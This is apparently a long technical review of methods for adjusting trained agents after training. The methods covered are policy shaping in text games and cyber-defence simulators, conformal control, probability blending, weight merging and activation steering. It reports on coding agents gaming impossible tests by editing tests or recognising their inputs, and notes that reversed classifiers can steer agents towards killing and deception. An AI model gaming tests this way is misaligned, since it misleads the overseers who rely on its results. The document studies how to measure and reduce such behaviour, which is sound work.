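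The coin can also choose between other players. The table below shows how many violations each mixture would commit if the coin were weighted so that the mixture earned as many points as shaping. "Classifier" means the player at α = 1. The figures are calculated from the published averages, and nobody has played these mixtures.

| Points (%) | Shaping | Reward-only or random | Reward-only or classifier | Conscience or random | Conscience or classifier |
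|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.2 (α = 0.2) | 106 | 125 | 122 | 103 | 100 |
| 16.7 (α = 0.4) | 102 | 117 | 113 | 102 | 98 |
| 15.6 (α = 0.5) | 100 | 113 | 109 | 101 | 97 |
| 14.9 (α = 0.6) | 99 | 110 | 106 | 101 | 97 |
| 13.0 (α = 0.8) | 96 | 104 | 99 | 100 | 95 |

At every setting, shaping beats both coins that use the reward-only agent. Someone who has a finished agent and cannot retrain it can use only these two coins, so the result favours shaping in that case.

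Mixing the conscience-trained agent with the classifier gives fewer violations than policy shaping at every setting. Mixing that agent with random play gives 103 violations at 19.2 per cent of points, three fewer than shaping, but shaping matches it at α = 0.4 and is slightly better at higher settings. Many of these differences are only one to three violations, too few to matter in a sample of ten games. Comparing the two agents directly is safer, and there the conscience-trained agent earns 8.5 percentage points more than the shaped agent for the same total violations. A developer who has yet to train an agent would do better to train it with a conscience than to shape it afterwards.

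The results also look less favourable to shaping when only the targeted violation is counted. Choosing at random between the reward-only agent and the deception classifier would give a deception score of about 81 at 15.6 per cent of points, compared with 79 for shaping. At 13.0 per cent of points, random choice would give 69, compared with 71 for shaping. Averaged over all ten targeted violations, shaping scores 102 and random choice 108 at α = 0.2, but at α = 0.8 shaping scores 79 and random choice 74.

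Strangely, mixing at every step reduces the one violation the classifier targets about as much as the coin does, but it reduces total violations much more.

### Steering towards violations

An experiment in the study's appendix suggests an explanation. Mujtaba and colleagues reversed the classifier so that it gave higher probabilities to actions likely to be violations, to show that people can steer agents in either direction. The table compares the reward-only agents when steered away from violations and when steered towards them.

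| α | Points, away | Points, towards | Total, away | Total, towards | Deception, away | Deception, towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 19.2 | 19.3 | 106 | 108 | 92 | 111 |
| 0.4 | 16.7 | 17.1 | 102 | 109 | 84 | 128 |
| 0.6 | 14.9 | 15.6 | 99 | 110 | 78 | 137 |
| 0.8 | 13.0 | 14.4 | 96 | 110 | 71 | 159 |

The gap in deception scores between the two directions grows from 19 at α = 0.2 to 88 at α = 0.8, so the classifier clearly affects how often the agent deceives people, and α controls the size of that effect.

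The unshaped agent scores 162 for total violations. Steering it away from violations at α = 0.2 lowers the total by 56, but steering it towards violations also lowers it, by 54. This suggests that the classifier's judgement of harm did not cause most of the fall, because reversing that judgement should then have raised the total. The agent also loses about a third of its points in either direction.

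The most likely explanation is that both forms of steering disrupt the agent's play. An agent that often departs from its plan reaches fewer of the scenes where a violation brings points, and it may also finish sooner. Its total violations then fall towards those of the random player, whichever way the classifier steers it. The researchers do not offer this explanation, which is inferred from the published averages. Average game lengths at each setting would help test it, as would a run in which the agent shares control with a player that chooses at random.

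It would also explain the strange result with the coin. The agent steered towards violations scores 108 for total violations at 19.3 per cent of points, while a coin flip between the reward-only agent and random play would give about 126 at the same share of points. Since even steering towards harm beats the coin on total violations, beating it is weak evidence that the classifier recognises and prevents harm. The targeted scores are better evidence, and they support a more modest claim about the benefit.

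Mujtaba and colleagues offer a different explanation for the weak effect of steering the reward-only agents towards violations. They suggest that these agents already commit so many violations that there is little room for more, and that false alarms from the classifiers may also distort the results. This could explain why the total does not rise above 162, but not why it falls to 108. Even at α = 0.8, agents steered towards a violation score lower on it than the unshaped agent for seven of the ten kinds. The killing score, for example, is 144 with steering towards killing and 162 without shaping.

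The direction of steering matters more at higher values of α, where the classifier has more influence over decisions. At α = 0.8, steering the right way results in 96 violations, 14 fewer than the 110 from steering the wrong way. At α = 0.2, the difference is only 2.

Steering the conscience-trained agents towards violations at α = 0.8 raised deception from 98 to 162 and killing from 102 to 163, about as high as for the unshaped reward-only agent or higher. Someone with access to α and the classifiers could therefore reverse much of the effect of that training, though the agents would earn only about half as many points.

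### How the unshaped agent chose its actions

The disruption may come from softmax rather than the classifier, because choosing actions by softmax lowers an agent's reward even without a classifier, as it did at the gate. The shaped agents used softmax, which is part of the mixing formula, but Mujtaba and colleagues do not specify how the unshaped agent chose its actions, and they report no run at α = 0.

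Both methods are common for agents of this type. *Zero-Shot Learning of Text Adventure Games with Sentence-Level Semantics* (2020) notes that such agents typically take the highest-valued action after training, though some choose at random in proportion to the action values or occasionally pick an action at random. The Kitware agents' design comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Natural Language Action Space* (2015), whose agent explored with softmax during training. Its softmax included a scaling factor, which acts as a temperature and can keep the probability of the best action high.

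If the unshaped agent always took its highest-valued action, then moving to α = 0.2 changed two things at once. The classifier was given a fifth of the weight in each decision, and the trained agent's four fifths now came from a softmax over its action values, which made its choices random. When those values are close together, a softmax without a scaling factor can make play almost random, so this second change might account for much of the drop in both points and violations.

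The published scores give some support to this suspicion. As α falls from 0.4 to 0.2, scores rise by 2.5 percentage points when the agents are steered away from violations and by 2.2 when they are steered towards them. If scores kept rising at the same rate, they would reach about 21.7 and 21.5 per cent respectively at α = 0, but the unshaped agent's published score is 29.67 per cent. For the conscience-trained agents, the same projection gives about 20 per cent in both directions, against a published 27.65. In all four cases, the projected score is about 8 percentage points below the published one.

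A sharp bend in the curve could produce the same gap without any change in how the agent chooses. In the vault example with ten choices and three levers, a perfect player succeeds 24 per cent of the time at α = 0.2 and 4.5 per cent at α = 0.4. A straight line through those two points would predict 43 per cent at α = 0, but the true figure is 100. The researchers also describe α = 0 as relying entirely on the base agent, which would be strictly true only if the unshaped agent also used softmax. The published results are consistent with either explanation.

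If softmax caused most of the drop in score, a lower temperature might recover many of the points at small values of α, but it might also bring back some of the violations. If the classifier caused the drop, the solution would be to apply it only in scenes where harm is possible. Running the agents at α = 0 would distinguish the two explanations without any new training.

### Ten games and the spread between them

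Ten games is a small sample for scores that vary this much. For six of the ten violations, the unshaped agent's standard deviation across games is larger than its average. Much of the average reduction could therefore come from a few very violent games, with agents in the other games doing little harm even before shaping. The researchers also trained only one agent of each kind per game, so luck during training affects the comparison with the conscience-trained agents.

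Mujtaba and colleagues tested whether agents shaped at α = 0.5 and α = 1 showed statistically significant differences from the unshaped agent. They did on most measures, but not on stealing, spying, trespassing or economic power, although the averages for all four fell. Trespassing had the largest average reduction at α = 0.5, from 197 to 93, but also by far the largest spread. The tests compare shaped agents only with the unshaped agent, so a significant result can still leave a shaped agent no better than random play, as with killing, which scores 101 at α = 0.5.

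Some of the scores also move erratically as α rises. The score for killing is 104 at α = 0.2, then 90, 101, 99 and 74 at the next four settings, and 50 at α = 1. Unfairness rises from 100 at α = 0.5 to 112 at α = 0.6. Mujtaba and colleagues attribute the weak results for both violations to inaccurate classifiers trained on few positive examples. Differences of about ten between neighbouring settings are probably noise, and an operator could not count on a small increase in α to reduce killing.

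Shaping made the scores much more uniform across games. For killing, the standard deviation fell from 190 to 22 at α = 0.5. This could reflect better conduct, but it would also happen if the agents played more like the random player, whose average score is 100 in every game by definition.

The reported scores for physical harm conflict. They are 85 at α = 0.5 and 62 at α = 1 in the main results, but 104 and 91 in the significance tests. The two sets agree for every other measure, apart from rounding. The main figures are probably correct, because 85 falls between the scores at α = 0.4 and α = 0.6, which are 90 and 82. If the higher figures are correct, players stay close to the random level of physical harm even when the classifier for it makes every decision.

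## Policy shaping tested on network defence

In the text games, it was hard to tell whether shaping prevented harm or mostly disrupted the agent's play. This is easier to judge in the network study by Mujtaba and colleagues, which measures both the defender's choices and the damage an attacker does. Each result is an average over five separately trained defenders, which differed very little.

The simulator extends CAGE 2, a public challenge to build a program that defends a small company network against scripted attackers (*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, 2023). The standard network has 13 machines in three sections separated by firewalls, so an attacker has to break into several machines to get from an employee's computer to the operational server. Mujtaba and colleagues use a 16-machine version with three extra servers. At each of 200 steps, the defender picks one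 of 178 actions, such as restoring a particular machine. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) uses a rewritten version of CAGE 2 that removes bugs from the original. Mujtaba and colleagues built on the original, so some of what their defenders learned may reflect bugs in the simulator.

### Three goals that the reward leaves out

Security engineers commonly divide their aims into confidentiality (keeping data from people who should not see it), integrity (preventing unauthorised changes) and availability (keeping services running). *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Cadet, Boboila and colleagues, 2025) illustrates these with a payroll system. Employees connect to a front-end server, log in through an authentication server and fetch their payslips from a database server. An attacker who reaches the database can steal the records,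 alter them or stop anyone from using them.

Cadet and colleagues combine the three kinds of damage in one number, the resilience drop:

resilience drop = Σᵢ wᵢ Σⱼ nⱼ · cost(i, j) / maximum.

Here wᵢ is the weight of goal i, nⱼ is the number of steps in which the attacker disrupts server j, and cost(i, j) is how much that disruption hurts goal i. The maximum is the harm the attacker would do by disrupting the most valuable server at every step, so the result lies between 0 and 1, and lower is better.

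Mujtaba and colleagues give confidentiality a weight of 0.6 and the other two goals 0.2 each, with equal costs. Each server's value follows from the goals it supports.

| Server | Goals it serves | Damage per disrupted step |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | all three | 1.0 |
| Database | confidentiality, availability | 0.8 |
| Front-end | integrity, availability | 0.4 |

The other measure, the alignment score, is the share of steps in which the defender picks an action that serves the chosen goal, such as restoring the database server when the goal is confidentiality. The resilience drop instead measures what happens to the servers.

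### Results on sixteen machines

The table gives the results for confidentiality against an attacker that wanders through the network looking for a critical server. The retrained defenders received a bonus of λ for helpful actions during training.

| Defender | Alignment | Reward | Resilience drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only watches | 0.00 | −3,199 | 0.61 |
| Trained for reward, untouched | 0.00 | −588 | 0.61 |
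| Shaped, α = 0.5 | 0.53 | −991 | 0.29 |
| Shaped, α = 1 | 1.00 | −3,648 | 0.27 |
| Retrained, λ = 1.5 | 0.53 | −658 | 0.28 |
| Retrained, λ = 3 | 0.90 | −723 | 0.27 |

The untouched agent is good at the job it was trained for, but it protects the critical servers no better than a defender that takes no action. This is probably because of its reward, not because the task is difficult. Cadet and colleagues trained a similar defender with a reward that did penalise disruption of the critical servers. That defender suffered an average of 99 disruptions per game, compared with 964 for one that only watched.

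Shaping at α = 0.5 cuts the damage by about half and keeps 85 per cent of the untouched agent's lead in reward over the watching defender. This is far better than the coin-flip baseline, in which either the untouched agent or the α = 1 agent is selected at random before each game. To match the shaped agent's reward, the baseline would have to use the α = 1 agent in 13 per cent of games, and its resilience drop would be about 0.57 instead of 0.29.

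Mixing probably works better here than in the text games because the defender can repair damage, whereas a text-game agent that kills the guard on an unlucky step cannot bring him back. If an attacker takes the database server, a defender at α = 0.5 takes two steps on average to make a helpful choice, instead of one, and the delay does little harm.

Raising α from 0.5 to 1 lowers reward by 2,657 points but reduces the resilience drop by only 0.02. Most of the remaining drop probably comes from damage to the front-end server, which the confidentiality goal does not cover. If the attacker disrupted only that server, a resilience drop of 0.27 would mean it did so in about two thirds of all steps. The integrity results fit this explanation. A defender that protects only the authentication and front-end servers leaves the database open. Each disruption there counts twice as much, and the resilience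 drop at α = 1 is 0.51.

The choice of weights therefore makes the confidentiality result look better. With equal weights on the three goals, a disrupted front-end server would count for 0.67 instead of 0.4, and the 0.27 would become about 0.45 if all of it came from that server.

At α = 1, the defender also earns less reward than one that only watches. Restoring machines accounts for less than half of the difference, since the defender would lose at most 200 points even if it restored one at every step. The rest may come from diverting the attacker. An unopposed attacker can stay on a critical server, where its presence doesn't reduce the defender's reward, but an attacker that keeps losing its foothold there may move to machines where its presence does. Against attackers that follow a direct path to their target, the α = 1 defender earns more than the watching one, which fits this explanation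 but does not prove it.

Retraining gives the best results on this network. The agent retrained with λ = 1.5 does slightly less damage than the agent shaped at α = 0.5, has the same alignment score and earns 333 more points of reward. The difference is larger for availability, which covers all three servers. There the agent retrained with λ = 3 has a resilience drop of 0.01 and a reward of −1,146, compared with 0.15 and −1,947 for the agent shaped at α = 0.5.

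### How far the alignment score follows α

Mujtaba and colleagues report that the alignment score rises almost in a straight line with α, at every network size. It could hardly do otherwise, because α is the probability that the outside signal makes the decision. The trained policy almost never picks a helpful action, and the outside signal almost always does, so the expected score is

(1 − α) × 0 + α × 1 = α.

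The score of 0.53 at α = 0.5 therefore provides very little evidence of how well shaping works. It confirms that the program mixed the two policies in the intended proportions. The same rule scores each action for the outside signal and decides which actions count as helpful, so a perfect score at α = 1 mainly shows that the defender followed the rule.

That perfect score is also a little surprising. The outside signal applies softmax to each action's distance from an ideal score. If 10 of the 178 actions were helpful and the rest were one unit further from the ideal, softmax would choose a helpful action only about 14 per cent of the time. A score that rounds to 1.00 would require a gap of about 8 units, so either the scores are on a large scale or the program differs from the published formula.

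The score can also mislead an operator who uses it to choose α. Mujtaba and colleagues look for the "knee" of the curve, the point after which further alignment requires giving up much more reward, and place it at an α between 0.75 and 0.79 against the wandering attacker. For confidentiality, α = 0.5 already achieves nearly all the reduction in damage, so an operator who chose α at the knee would probably lose reward and gain little except a higher score.

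### Raising the weight only under attack

A fixed α lowers reward even when nobody is attacking the protected servers. Mujtaba and colleagues therefore also test an adaptive rule, which sets α to 1 when the defender observes a hit on a protected server and to 0 otherwise. With this rule, the operator only chooses which servers trigger the switch, instead of choosing a value for α between 0 and 1.

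On the 16-machine network, the adaptive defender had an alignment score of 0.52 for confidentiality, a reward of −970 and a resilience drop of 0.28. This is only slightly better than a fixed α of 0.5. The advantage is clearer when the attacker ignores the critical servers and goes for the operational one:

| Defender (confidentiality) | Reward when critical servers are not attacked |
|---|---|
| Untouched | −729 |
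| Adaptive | −731 |
| Shaped, α = 0.5 | −804 |
| Retrained, λ = 3 | −774 |
| Shaped, α = 1 | −2,964 |

The adaptive rule barely reduces reward here, because intervention is rarely needed. For availability, the adaptive agent earns −724, while the agent retrained with λ = 3 earns −955 against the same attacker, because it applies its new priorities in every game, even when they aren't needed.

The alignment score is an even worse measure of the adaptive defender. Since this defender takes helpful actions almost only when α is 1, its score is roughly the share of steps in which it detected a problem on a protected server. A defender that kept attackers away from those servers entirely would score close to zero. The score of 0.52 is also hard to reconcile with the researchers' finding that damage to the confidentiality servers falls to near zero within 20 steps, unless the rule also reacts to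 intrusions that have not yet disrupted anything.

The rule's main weakness is that it reacts only after damage has occurred. If the attacker takes a server at step t, the defender sees this only at step t + 1, and until then it follows the policy that ignores the server. This delay matters little for availability, because a brief outage does users little harm. It matters much more for confidentiality, because restoring a database server does not bring back records the attacker has already copied. The resilience drop counts disrupted steps, so a brief theft adds little to it.

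Mujtaba and colleagues suggest raising α at early signs of an attack instead. Experiments by Cadet and colleagues support this idea, although they changed the agents' training. Much like the adaptive rule, one of their defenders could choose only recovery actions whenever it detected a compromised machine. It had 29 disruptions per game, compared with 99 for the ordinary defender. Another also set up decoys in quiet periods, before any attack had succeeded, and had 2.

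### Larger networks

To see whether the methods work at scale, Mujtaba and colleagues built networks of 31, 46 and 61 machines. The largest has 12 critical servers, 673 possible actions and games of 500 steps. They trained new agents for each size and increased the amount of training in proportion.

Retraining failed severely on the network of 46 machines, but the result depended on the goal and the size of the bonus. With λ = 3, the retrained agent's alignment score for availability was only 0.06, down from 0.89 on the smallest network. Its scores for confidentiality and integrity were 0.55 and 0.74, and on both goals it was better aligned and earned more reward than the agent shaped at α = 0.5. With the smaller bonus of λ = 1.5, all three alignment scores were 0.05 or lower.

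The results for 61 machines against the wandering attacker are worse for retraining, though not as bad as the alignment scores alone suggest.

| Goal | Defender | Alignment | Reward | Resilience drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Only watches | 0.00 | −9,248 | 0.63 |
| None | Untouched | 0.00 | −2,358 | 0.61 |
| Confidentiality | Shaped, α = 0.5 | 0.50 | −4,560 | 0.31 |
| Confidentiality | Adaptive | 0.52 | −4,332 | 0.32 |
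| Confidentiality | Retrained, λ = 3 | 0.06 | −4,028 | 0.35 |
| Integrity | Shaped, α = 0.5 | 0.51 | −4,639 | 0.61 |
| Integrity | Adaptive | 0.52 | −4,500 | 0.62 |
| Integrity | Retrained, λ = 3 | 0.21 | −4,224 | 0.63 |
| Availability | Shaped, α = 0.5 | 0.51 | −17,833 | 0.14 |
| Availability | Adaptive | 0.52 | −17,074 | 0.08 |
| Availability | Retrained, λ = 3 | 0.00 | −2,938 | 0.61 |

For confidentiality, the retrained agent's alignment score has fallen almost to zero, but the agent prevents nearly as much damage as shaping does and earns slightly more reward. Its training therefore did not fail when judged by damage, and the agent may have learned to stop attacks with a few well-timed actions.

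When the goal is to protect integrity, no method reduces the overall damage, although shaping keeps the alignment score at 0.51. The attacker probably does more harm at the databases when the defender guards the other servers. The damage to integrity itself may still have fallen, but an operator who cares about all three goals would have lost more than 2,000 points of reward for no gain.

The retrained agent clearly fails only on availability, where the damage is the same as with the untouched agent. Shaping does protect the 12 servers, but at α = 0.5 the shaped agent loses almost twice as much reward as a defender that only watches. An operator would have to value those servers very highly to accept that loss.

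At α = 1, the availability defender's reward was −47,764, or about −96 a step, which is lower than the published reward formula allows. Under that formula, the defender would lose at most 78 points a step, even if the attacker held all 61 machines and disrupted a service while the defender restored a machine. The simulator must therefore count something that the formula leaves out, perhaps several disruptions at once. The comparisons between methods can still be fair, but readers can't use these rewards to work out how many machines the attacker held.

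The adaptive defender does much better against attackers that take a direct path to a critical server. None of the defenders had faced these attackers in training. On 61 machines, it lowers the resilience drop from 0.88 to 0.18 against the attacker that targets confidentiality, while reward falls only from −1,083 to −1,319. Results are similar for attackers with the other two goals. This is the study's strongest evidence for shaping on a large network, because the retrained agent has a resilience drop of 0.38 for confidentiality and 0.67 for availability against the same kind of attacker.

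Mujtaba and colleagues did not test their suggestion that the bonus became too rare to learn from. They tried no bonus above 3, and every agent used a plain neural network with two layers of 256 units. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) notes that having many actions makes it hard for such agents to learn, and proposes changes to the agent that may help, so retraining might work with a different design. However, Symes Thompson and Mavroudis (2024), in *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, found that a more flexible network did much better than a plain one across varied layouts but only equally well when they trained both on a single layout, as Mujtaba and colleagues did.

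Shaping also does not remove the need to retrain when the computer network grows. As *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025) points out, a plain neural network needs an input of fixed size, so one trained on 16 machines cannot handle 31. A company that adds machines would have to train a new defender before shaping its policy.

### Setting the weight from observed violations

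The adaptive rule jumps between 0 and 1 and has no target for how much damage is acceptable. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, describe a way to adjust a control gradually until the average harm stays near a chosen limit. Their control number grows as decisions become bolder. Written for a shaping weight, which grows as decisions become more cautious, their update rule is

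αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + η(ℓₜ − ε).

Here ℓₜ is the harm observed at step t, on a scale from 0 to 1, ε is the limit on average harm, and η sets how quickly the weight α reacts. Suppose a violation counts as a harm of 1, ε is 0.05 and η is 0.1. Each violation then raises α by 0.095, and each clean step lowers it by 0.005, so it takes 19 clean steps to cancel one violation. If violations happen more often than once in 20 steps, α rises. The program treats any value of α above 1 as 1 and any value below 0 as 0.

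The guarantee follows from adding up all the updates over T steps and rearranging:

average harm = ε + (αₜ₊₁ − α₁) / (ηT), with t = T.

If the weight never rises above some fixed value, the last term shrinks towards zero as T grows, and average harm ends up no higher than the limit. This holds whatever the attacker does and however poor the agent's predictions are, because the sum does not depend on where the violations come from.

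What stops the weight from rising forever is a safe fallback. Lekeufack and colleagues require a setting at which average harm stays within the limit after at most K steps, whatever happens. If that setting is α = 1 and the weight starts at 0, the bound is

average harm ≤ ε + (1/η + K) / T.

With η = 0.1 and K = 1, the bound after 200 steps is 0.105, about twice the limit of 0.05. After 2,000 steps it is about 0.056. A single game on the small network is therefore too short for a tight guarantee with this η. A larger η would tighten the bound but make the defender's behaviour less steady.

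Neither Kitware study clearly provides such a fallback. On the small network, the defender at α = 1 still has a resilience drop of 0.09 for availability. If ε were 0.05 and ℓₜ measured that damage, the weight would probably climb to 1 and stay there, and the operator would lose most of the reward without meeting the limit. In the text games, total violations are close to the random player's even at α = 1. The availability agent retrained with λ = 3 had a resilience drop of 0.01 and would make a better fallback on the small network, but someone would have to train it first.

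A limit on average harm also allows harm at the worst moments. Lekeufack and colleagues tested their rule on a simulated robot crossing a crowded square, which was meant to stay at least two metres from the nearest person on average. At the slowest setting, the robot averaged 3.3 metres but still collided with someone. At faster settings, it reached its goal in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision. A robot that always used the most cautious setting never arrived.

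Long quiet periods create a similar problem. With the numbers above, 1,000 clean steps would lower the stored weight by 5, and shaping would then resume only after more than 50 violations. An operator can prevent this by keeping the stored weight at or above 0. The guarantee still holds because this change can only make the control stricter.

The rule also provides no guarantee about reward, as Lekeufack and colleagues acknowledge, and it requires a measurement of harm after each decision. A network defender sees only part of what happens, so if it misses an intrusion, the rule treats that step as harmless and lowers α while the attacker is still inside.

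An operator who does not want to learn from violations in live use can calibrate beforehand. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from a policy that people already know to be safe enough and a second policy trained for performance. They combine the two with a cap β:

π(a) ∝ min(π_trained(a), β · π_safe(a)).

At the gate, suppose the safe policy kills the guard with probability 0.01 and otherwise deceives him or walks round him about equally often. With β = 2, the combined policy kills him about 5 per cent of the time, deceives him 69 per cent of the time and walks round him 26 per cent of the time. A larger β lets the combined policy follow the trained policy more closely. Prinster and colleagues estimate the harm at each value of β from records of the safe policy's past behaviour. They start with a low, cautious value and raise it, stopping before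 the estimate, plus a margin for error, exceeds the limit.

In one test, a language model proposed sequences for a simulated protein design task in which many sequences are unusable. Without the cap, more than 80 per cent of its proposals were soon unusable. A moderate cap reduced that share and slightly improved the best designs, because the model wasted fewer attempts.

The guarantee covers average harm rather than any single decision, and it assumes that the situations an agent meets will resemble those in the records. That assumption is reasonable for many design problems, but a network attacker can study the defender and change tactics as soon as calibration ends.

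## Adjusting language-model agents after training

A text-game agent chooses from a short menu, so a program can score every option before the agent acts. A language model writes its actions one word at a time, giving a probability to every word in a vocabulary of many thousands and then picking one. A coding agent may produce hundreds of words this way before it changes a file. Scoring each word for harm would not help much, because a line of code that deletes a test can use the same words as a line that repairs one. The main controls for language models instead use the difference between two trained models or change a model's internal state.

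The effect of such a control also depends on what the training rewarded. In preference training, the reward comes from people's judgements and already covers some of what counts as good conduct, so strengthening its influence should usually improve a model's behaviour. When a model is trained to pass software tests, a cheat that the tests miss gets the same reward as a correct solution, so strengthening the reward's influence could make the model cheat more.

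### Blending the word probabilities of two models

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, looked for a way to adjust preference training without repeating it. In such training, developers usually maximise

expected r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where y is a whole answer, r(y) is its preference reward, π₀ is the model before this training, and β sets the price of moving away from π₀. If β is too large, the model hardly changes. If it is too small, the model gains reward at the expense of fluency. Finding a good value normally means training a separate model for each candidate.

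This is the problem that reweighting solves, with reward in place of harm, so the ideal trained model π₁ has the same form:

π₁(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Liu and colleagues use this to work out what a different β would have produced:

1. The formula implies that exp(r(y)/β) is proportional to π₁(y)/π₀(y), the factor by which training changed the probability of the answer.
2. Replacing β with β/λ multiplies the exponent by λ, which raises that factor to the power λ.
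3. The adjusted model is therefore π_λ(y) ∝ π₀(y) · (π₁(y)/π₀(y))^λ.

The reward does not appear in the last line, so anyone who has both models can make the adjustment without the preference data. At λ = 0 the result is the old model, at λ = 1 it is the trained one, and values above 1 go further than the training did. The formula is exact for whole answers but requires a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute. Liu and colleagues therefore approximate it by applying it one word at a time.

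Suppose somebody asks for help with a fraud, and the answer can begin only with "Sure" or "Sorry".

| λ | Probability of "Sure" | Probability of "Sorry" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (old model) | 80% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 60% |
| 1 (trained model) | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 99.7% |

Averaging the two models' probabilities, as the Kitware studies do with an agent and a classifier, would leave "Sure" at 45 per cent. No weighted average of the two could bring it below 10 per cent.

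Liu and colleagues demonstrated the effect with Zephyr, a chat model with 7 billion weights. Asked how to make a fake credit card, it gave instructions at λ = 0, expressed disapproval but gave a general overview at λ = 1/6, and warned against the crime at λ = 1. At λ = 10, the warning started to become incoherent. The formula suggests this happens because a large λ can favor words that neither model would normally use. Suppose a word has a probability of one in a million under the old model and one in ten thousand under the new one. Training multiplied its probability by 100, compared with 4.5 for "Sorry", so at λ = 10 it would take almost all of the probability.

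Running two models side by side also doubles the time and memory needed for each answer. Liu and colleagues found that a blend behaves much like a model retrained with the corresponding β, so they suggest using blends to find a good β and then retraining once with that value.

*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) extends the idea to several models, each trained for a different reward. With the KL penalty and weights that add up to 1, its rule for two models is

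π(y) ∝ π₁(y)^w₁ · π₂(y)^w₂,

so an operator could give a weight of 0.7 to a helpful model and 0.3 to a cautious one.

Later work has tried to reduce the computation these methods need and the risk of choosing a bad setting. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) trains a single model to imitate the blend. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) requires no chosen weights and aims for answers that do well even under the worst possible weighting. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) examines a related method that adds a reward model's score while the language model writes. At higher strengths, answers could earn more reward while GPT-4 judged them worse. Capping the reward lowered the score but produced answers that GPT-4 rated higher, so setting such a control too high can cause reward hacking without any further training.

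The derivation does not require r to be a preference reward. If π₁ had learned from software tests, a λ below 1 would weaken their influence. This should reduce cheating but also skill, because both earned reward and the formula does not distinguish between them.

### Averaging the weights

A cheaper alternative is to average the weights of the two models:

θ = (1 − λ)θ₀ + λθ₁,

where θ₀ and θ₁ are the full lists of weights. The result is a single model that costs no more to run than either original. *Rewarded soups* (2023) applied this to models trained for different rewards, and reports that moving between their weights yields Pareto-optimal trade-offs.

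However, averaging two networks' weights does not always average their behaviour. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by a and then by b. It triples its input if a = 1 and b = 3, or if a = 3 and b = 1. Averaging those two versions gives a = 2 and b = 2, which multiplies the input by four. The error shrinks quickly as the two versions get closer, which probably helps explain why the method works best on copies of one original model that training has changed only a little. In Liu and colleagues' tests, averaging weights performed worse than blending probabilities.

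*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* describes an early study by Lin and colleagues, in which preference training made language models worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Merging models worked best among the remedies they tried, though a slight loss in performance remained.

Equal changes in the averaging weight can have unequal effects. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) averaged the original and instruction-trained versions of two models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, at weights from 0.1 to 0.9. Scores on a test of toxic language got worse as the share of the original model rose, then levelled off near that model's own score, so adjusting the weight within the flat part of the range would have little effect. *SafeMERGE* (2025) merges only selected layers of a model trained on mathematics with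 those of a safety-trained one. It finds the best balance when the safety-trained model supplies between 10 and 40 per cent of the merged weights.

Merging can also worsen both alignment and performance on ordinary tasks. In *AlignMerge* (2025), models merged by simple averaging often gave technical hints in response to harmful requests and did worse on ordinary tasks. All of these tests score single answers, so they are weak evidence about an agent carrying out a long plan. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) points out that researchers have studied the effect of merging on misaligned behaviour much less than the effect of steering, although developers use merging more often.

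### Adding a direction to the activations

Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the calculation while the model runs. At each layer, a language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. To find a direction for cheating, researchers can record the activations while a model writes about cheating and while it writes about refusing to cheat, average each set, and subtract one average from the other. They scale the difference to length 1 and call it v. During later use, a program changes the activations h by

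h ← h + s·v,

where s is the steering strength. A negative s moves the model away from cheating.

The shaping weight α has a natural endpoint at α = 1, where a known classifier makes every decision. The strength s has no such endpoint, and a very large s only pushes the activations far outside the range the model encountered in training. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that people currently choose the strength by trial and error. A strength that is too low has no meaningful effect, and one that is too high degrades performance.

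A refinement called activation capping intervenes only when necessary. Let p be the amount of v already present in h, and let τ be the highest amount allowed. The program then applies

h ← h − max(0, p − τ)·v.

With a cap of −4, an activation with p = 3 loses 7 units of v, and one with p = −6 does not change. The cap resembles the rule that shapes a network defender only when it detects an attack, and it should disturb fewer harmless choices than adding the same amount everywhere.

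### Coding agents with impossible tests

ImpossibleBench alters the tests in a set of programming tasks so that no honest solution can pass, which makes it useful for testing these controls on agents. An agent can report the problem or submit honest code that fails, but it can pass only by cheating, for example by editing a test or writing code that recognises the test's input. Any control that stops the cheating therefore also deprives the agent of the reward for passing, so researchers want to know whether the agent can still solve ordinary tasks.

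*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) measured both with Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba. The agent could take up to 120 turns per task, and some runs lasted three or four hours. The researchers found a cheating direction from 24 recorded runs, then tested it on 30 other tasks, running each twice. They measured the solve rate on the original versions of the same tasks, which had correct tests.

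| Control | Cheated (%) | Submitted honestly (%) | Solved original task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 60 | 75 |
| Cap at 0 | 10 | 67 | 75 |
| Cap at −4 | 5 | 78 | 77 |
| Cap at −8 | 3 | 72 | 77 |
| Cap at −12 | 0 | 75 | 72 |
| Cap at −16 | 0 | 85 | 73 |
| Written instructions | 2 | 78 | 77 |

With the cap at −4, cheating fell by about four fifths and the solve rate did not fall. An operator who instead cut cheating to 5 per cent by leaving the agent idle on randomly chosen tasks would have to skip about four tasks in five, and the solve rate would drop to about 14 per cent.

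The experiment is too small to rule out a moderate loss of skill. With 60 runs at each setting, a measured solve rate of 75 per cent is compatible with a true rate between 65 and 83 per cent. Some agents that stopped cheating may also simply have failed to finish, which the solve rate does not measure. In the table, 13 per cent of runs on the impossible tasks ended in neither cheating nor an honest submission without steering, and this rose to 25 per cent at caps of −8 and −12.

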